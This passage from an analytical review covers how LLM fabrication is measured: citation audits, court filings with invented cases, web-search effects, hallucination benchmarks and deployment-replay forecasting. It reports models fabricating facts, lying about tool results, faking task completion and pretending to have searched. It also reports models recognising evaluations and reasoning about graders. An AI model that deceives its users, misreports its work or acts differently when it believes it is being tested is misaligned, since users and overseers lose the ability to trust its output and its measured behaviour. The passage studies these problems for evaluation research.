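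Extraction errors can also far outnumber the fabricated citations an auditor wants to count. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a phantom citation rate of 17% in 50 survey papers about language models. The revised version, which uses reference lists taken from the papers' source files, puts the rate at about 0.14%. Zhao and colleagues' baseline protects against such errors as long as they stay constant over time.

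Audits that confirm each case by hand find few fabricated references, but the number is rising. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, spread over seven publications.

### Invented cases in court

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material since 2023, a figure from a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. Most involve people who represent themselves. The database tracks court decisions (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), so it leaves out filings with invented cases that nobody noticed.

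Other counts use different criteria. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists reviewing published judgments found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Some of these involve witness statements rather than citations. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) describes a tracker that has reached 100 UK cases, including both suspected and confirmed ones.

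These counts can't be converted to a rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Hicks also cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. As use grows and judges and opponents look harder for mistakes, the number of cases could rise even if models fabricate less often. The counts do show that people with a strong reason to check authorities still miss invented ones.

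Court filings can also misrepresent real cases, an error that a probe with invented names can't catch. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer whose filing cited real cases but included quotations that did not exist. A search for the case names would not have revealed the problem. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place, and the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

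### What web search changes

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. This should make invented names much easier to handle, since failing to find a nonexistent paper is a clear reason to abstain. A search on an obscure real subject is more likely to return partial matches, such as an abstract, a paper on a related topic or a page that mentions the right author. The model then has something real to cite but may not have the passage it needs.

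HalluHard's results fit this account. With search, faulty references on research questions fell to about 7% of claims for both models, but unsupported content remained at 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the share of claims with a correct reference but unsupported content fell only from 47.2% to 46.2% (last row of the table), so almost all of its improvement came from fewer faulty references. For Opus 4.5, that share fell by half.

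Fan and colleagues offer two likely reasons. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Opus also cited more encyclopedia pages, while GPT cited more research papers. So Opus may have done better partly because it chose sources it could read in full. That would be sensible for a general question but less useful to someone who needs the original research.

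The benefit of search also depends on the subject. On medical guidelines, search cut Opus's overall failure rate from 85.6% to 29.2%. On legal questions, it cut Opus's rate from 44.8% to 33.0%, while GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6%.

Search does not rule out invented sources either. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references rose most steeply from mid-2024, well after people began using chatbots to write. They suggest the arrival of AI search and research assistants may explain the delay. If so, search could make each reference less likely to be fabricated and still increase the total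 number of fabrications, because people ask for many more references.

An evaluator who wants to predict errors in a product with search has to test it with search on. A test with an invented name would then probably be too easy to be informative, because a failed search suggests that the name is invented. The remaining errors are mostly about the content of real sources.

### Both tests on the same models

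No published study appears to compare models' scores on invented citations with how often they fabricate when asked for sources. Fan and colleagues come closest, because HalluHard contains both open questions with citations and the side experiment with invented paper titles, but they don't compare the two sets of results.

On the short questions, reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more and tended to make DeepSeek's models abstain less. With reasoning, the number of incorrect references in the cited research conversations fell from 166 to 152 for GPT-5.2 and rose from 331 to 433 for DeepSeek. This is what one would expect if the same caution affected both tasks. But the total number of references checked is not given, the GPT-5.2 change is small, and there are only two pairs of models.

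The overall failure rate fell slightly in both families, from 79.4% to 75.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 90.1% to 88.6% for DeepSeek, so it doesn't follow the same pattern. If abstention on short questions predicts anything about cited answers, it more likely predicts whether the references exist than whether they support the claims.

In a proper study, researchers would ask each model about invented papers, request references on subjects of varying obscurity, and then ask the model about the titles it had just produced, mixed with real ones. The last step would show whether a model that rejects the researchers' invented titles also rejects its own. If it does, a developer could have the model check each list of references before the user sees it, and the model's score on the researchers' invented titles would indicate how well that check is likely to work.

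## Real conversations: measured fabrication and attempts to forecast it

A few research groups have measured errors in real chatbot conversations, the outcome that a probe is supposed to predict. The error rates they report range from nearly one in three responses to about one in 300, mostly because the groups count different things.

### Errors in ordinary chats

For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) collected 400 conversations that people had with 25 language models between April and August 2023. Each conversation has two questions and two responses. Human annotators found a hallucination in 251 of the 800 responses (31.4%).

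Many of these errors are not fabrications. In 85 cases the response didn't fit the request, as when a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model explained what they are. Nine responses contradicted themselves or the conversation. The other 157, or 19.6% of all responses, conflicted with facts, but these include reasoning mistakes as well as invented details. In one, the model got the energy of a falling object wrong.

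The error rate was highest, at 60%, for maths and number problems and for dates and calendars. Probes with invented names don't test either topic. Topics averaged only 33 responses each, so a 60% rate has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

Ren and colleagues' selection method probably left out many questions about obscure subjects. They removed any conversation that had an element such as a personal name blanked out in the source data, which would exclude many questions about little-known people. They also picked the conversations closest to the centre of each topic, which favours typical questions over unusual ones.

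Another filter gives some evidence about what people use chatbots for. Ren and colleagues dropped groups of conversations that mainly involved writing stories or code, because annotators can't judge these objectively. That cut the pool from about 48,000 conversations to 25,600, so nearly half were in groups where users probably ask for few facts about named things.

Measuring errors in open conversation is also difficult. The three annotators agreed only moderately on the 200 conversations they all read, and one of them labelled the other 200 alone. Ren and colleagues then had six language models look for hallucinations in the same responses, without web search. Calculated from the published precision and recall, the share of responses flagged was about 14% for Mistral 7B and about 42% for Gemma 3 27B. An evaluator could have reported either figure as the error rate, depending on which model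 they used.

### The names that users bring up

An older benchmark, *WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), gives a better idea of the subjects users ask about. It uses proper names extracted from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers searched the web for each name and kept 7,917, from Nigeria to a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA. The search found no Wikipedia page for 52% of those kept.

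Fifteen models then wrote a paragraph about each name, and an automatic checker compared the claims with the web pages. In a comparison of eight of the models, all wrote fully correct paragraphs less often about names without a Wikipedia page than about names with one. HalluLens's Wikipedia-based questions leave out this harder half of the names.

Three of the models also took the HalluLens probe. The last column below is a rough estimate, calculated from how often each model responds, how many claims it makes and what share of them the checker supports.

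| Model | Invented names accepted (HalluLens) | Unsupported claims per question about a user's name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 7.4 |

The probe puts the three models in the right order, but this is weak evidence that it predicts fabrication on real questions. Haiku and GPT-4o score too closely on the probe for their order to mean much, and the two benchmarks may have used different versions of Mistral 7B. When Zhao, Goyal and colleagues reviewed claims that the checker had rejected, about a fifth to a quarter were not mistakes. Users also supplied only the names, not the questions asked about them.

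WildHallucinations doesn't show how often users ask about things that don't exist, because Zhao, Goyal and colleagues removed names for which they found no usable web pages and don't report how many they removed. These names would include private projects, misspellings and characters from users' own stories, as well as things that users wrongly believe exist. Some would probably be references that a chatbot had fabricated earlier.

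No one appears to have published a count of such names, so the share of invented names in the query-mix formula is still a guess. Repeating the extraction on WildChat and checking by hand a sample of the names that return nothing would give a first estimate.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A team at OpenAI has tried to forecast misbehaviour in deployment without using artificial questions at all. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, work as follows:

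1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Another model, with a fixed grading prompt for each type of misbehaviour, counts how often that type occurs. This rate is the forecast.
4. After the release, the same grading prompts go over real replies from the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

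The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 types of misbehaviour. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. The team finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

Across the 60 combinations of misbehaviour type and model release, forecasts and outcomes correlate at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences. But any method that reflects which types are common will achieve a high correlation, because some types are far more common than others. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts, as the team defines it, in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in about five. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and outcome, compared with 0.87 from assuming that every rate would stay where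 it was for GPT-5.2.

The simulation is more useful when rates change substantially. Eleven of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted eight of them more accurately than the no-change assumption did. It was more accurate for only three of the other nine.

### The forecast for fabricated facts

One of the 20 types is called Fabricated Facts. The table gives its rates and those of four related types, per 100,000 replies.

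| Type of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated Facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Conceals Uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misrepresenting Work Completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying About Tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator Hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It predicted that the rate of Fabricated Facts would halve, but the rate rose by a fifth.

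This miss affected the study's main result. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the no-change assumption overall. They scored each forecast p against the outcome, in which K of N replies showed the misbehaviour, with

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower loss is better, and a forecast that is far too low for a common problem adds a lot to the loss. The simulation's average loss was no lower than that of the no-change assumption, and Fabricated Facts was its worst result by that comparison. Without that type, the simulation would have had the lower average loss, although its success with Lying About Tools helped it almost as much as Fabricated Facts hurt it.

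Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real product, not to changes in what users ask. They generated the replies with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT, and have since fixed this. The largest error, a forecast 21 times too low, was for Calculator Hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. This behavior depends directly on tools.

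GPT-5.2's rate of 267.7 per 100,000, or 0.27%, is less than a hundredth of the 31.4% that Ren and colleagues found. The two rates measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that models became 100 times more reliable in two years. Ren and colleagues counted any incorrect or inconsistent response. Fabricated Facts covers only replies that present something as true although the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't, which excludes honest mistakes. The OpenAI sample also includes the stories and code that Ren and colleagues left out, and a model graded the replies.

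The measured rate may depend heavily on what counts as a fabrication. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 (the safety report that accompanies the model's release), 5.8% of responses contained at least one major factual error, according to a summary by the news site Aigazine. That is about 20 times the model's Fabricated Facts rate. The prompts were designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations but were not the ones used to measure Fabricated Facts, so the definition may not account for the whole difference.

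The definition also makes Fabricated Facts a poor match for the invented-name probe. A model that mistakes an invented printer for a real one fails the probe, but its reply belongs in Fabricated Facts only if the model's reasoning shows that it knew better. Conceals Uncertainty, which covers presenting uncertain information as certain, is a closer match for guessing about an obscure subject. A proper study of the probe would need a grading prompt that flags unsupported details whether or not the model's reasoning shows doubt.

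### Deliberately difficult prompts as an analogy

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a conventional test that OpenAI reports in its system cards, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, so they provide no direct evidence about fabrication. But as with a fictitious-entity probe, the evaluator picks inputs that tend to cause failures and hopes that the failure rate reflects behaviour on ordinary inputs.

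In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so the results showed no change. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the difficult prompts in seven.

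The table uses the published rates to compare whole models, combining the eight categories other than extremism. The middle column is the average failure rate on difficult prompts, and the last column is the sum of the rates in real use.

| Model | Failures on difficult prompts | Disallowed content per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.7% | 195 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.8% | 231 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 224 |
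| GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 270 |

Models' ranking on the test is unrelated to their ranking by fabrication rate in real use. GPT-5.4 has the second-best test score but the highest fabrication rate in use, while GPT-5 has the third-best score but the lowest rate. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures on the test halved, but the rate in use fell by just 3%. Changes in users' requests over time may explain some of the mismatch. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than they did between successive models.

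The difficult prompts predicted real rates better once the team calibrated them. For each category, the team fitted a line relating three earlier models' test scores to their rates in real use, then used it to estimate GPT-5.4's rate. The estimate was within a factor of about two of the real rate in seven of nine categories. The exceptions were non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, where GPT-5.4's failure rate on the test was 0.0%. The estimates for these were 0.7 and 0.1 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rates were 11.4 and 4.6.

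A similar conversion for invented names might also work for models with middling scores but fail for those that accept almost no invented names. OpenAI had already run into this problem with an older test of disallowed content. By GPT-5, its models passed nearly all of that test, so the test no longer showed small changes, and the company introduced the harder prompts.

Outside researchers, who can't replay private conversations, can use WildChat instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations for each of three models. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For types of misbehaviour such as Fabricated Facts, the average error was a factor of 2.5 when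 the grader could read the model's reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, as is usual for outsiders. This is accurate enough for a first check of the probe. A group could run the probe and the replay on a dozen models and see whether those that accept fewer invented names also fabricate less in the replayed conversations.

### Would a model recognise the probe as a test?

A probe could also mislead if models behave more carefully when they suspect a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The main clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py.

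Those evaluations covered coding, competition maths, other difficult questions and scenarios designed to elicit scheming or cheating. None used invented names, and no published study appears to have tested whether models recognise questions about invented names as tests. Such questions would be harder to recognise, since a user might well ask about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. But a model that concludes that the bookstore doesn't exist could treat that as some evidence of a trick.

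Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about being tested without a prompt to do so. GPT-5.2 reasoned about graders or oversight in 0.12% of real conversations. The share was higher in every group of evaluations, ranging from 0.84% to 76%, with the highest rates in scenarios about scheming and cheating. A short factual question would probably be near the low end.

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often, with limited effects so far. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity appears to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra received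 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed such awareness. Suspicion of a test therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, at least not suspicion that the model put into words.

None of this concerns factual questions, but researchers could easily apply the same detector to them. They could mix probe questions with real users' short questions about obscure subjects and test whether a model can distinguish the two. If it can't, recognition of the probe questions as tests is unlikely to distort the results much.

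### What system cards report

OpenAI's system cards give error rates for ChatGPT conversations but don't appear to report scores for invented names alongside them. GPT-4o is one of the few models with both kinds of figure, though they come from different sources. On HalluLens, it fabricated answers for about 42% of invented names and 43% of real questions. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the release of GPT-5, shows major errors in 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses to real users. The lower rate is unsurprising, because GPT-4o could search the web and many users ask easier questions. The comparison shows that a model's fabrication rate on invented names isn't a direct estimate of its error rate in real conversations, but one model isn't enough to tell whether the test ranks models correctly.

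| Model, with browsing | Claims that were incorrect | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 (main version) | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

Readers can't safely compare such figures across system cards. Aigazine reports later figures for GPT-5 Thinking of 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. The claim rate is about a quarter of the one in the chart, and the response rate is about one and a half times as high, so the method or the prompts must have changed. In the later set, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking, at 8.8% of responses, and GPT-5.2 Thinking did better, at 5.8%.

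The figures for GPT-6 Astra are even harder to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI first announced hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, then changed them to 2% and 9.4%, and later changed them back. The company told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact setup, but that variation is about as large as Astra's rate itself. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items for this benchmark.

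The Astra card contains one test that resembles an invented-name probe, in that the evaluator needs no answer key. OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a web search but made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often they failed to admit this. Sol's failure rate was more than ten times Astra's on this test, and more than four times Astra's on coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports. In the replayed coding tasks, minor flags, which include deception and concealed uncertainty, appeared in 19.5% of tasks with Sol and 13.6% with Astra. These tests measure different behaviours, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is smallest where the tasks are most like ordinary work.

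A newer model can be less cautious than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that, without web access, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. A test with invented names would miss this change if the model has become more willing to answer only on subjects it partly knows.

The Astra card reports factual errors in chat using conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a mistake. Astra made substantially fewer errors in these than Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged mistake. OpenAI warns that the rates are much higher than in normal use, because the set consists of cases that tend to cause errors. The set probably also has too few fabrications about obscure subjects, because users can flag only the errors they notice, and someone who asks about a little-known paper often cannot tell that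 the answer is invented.
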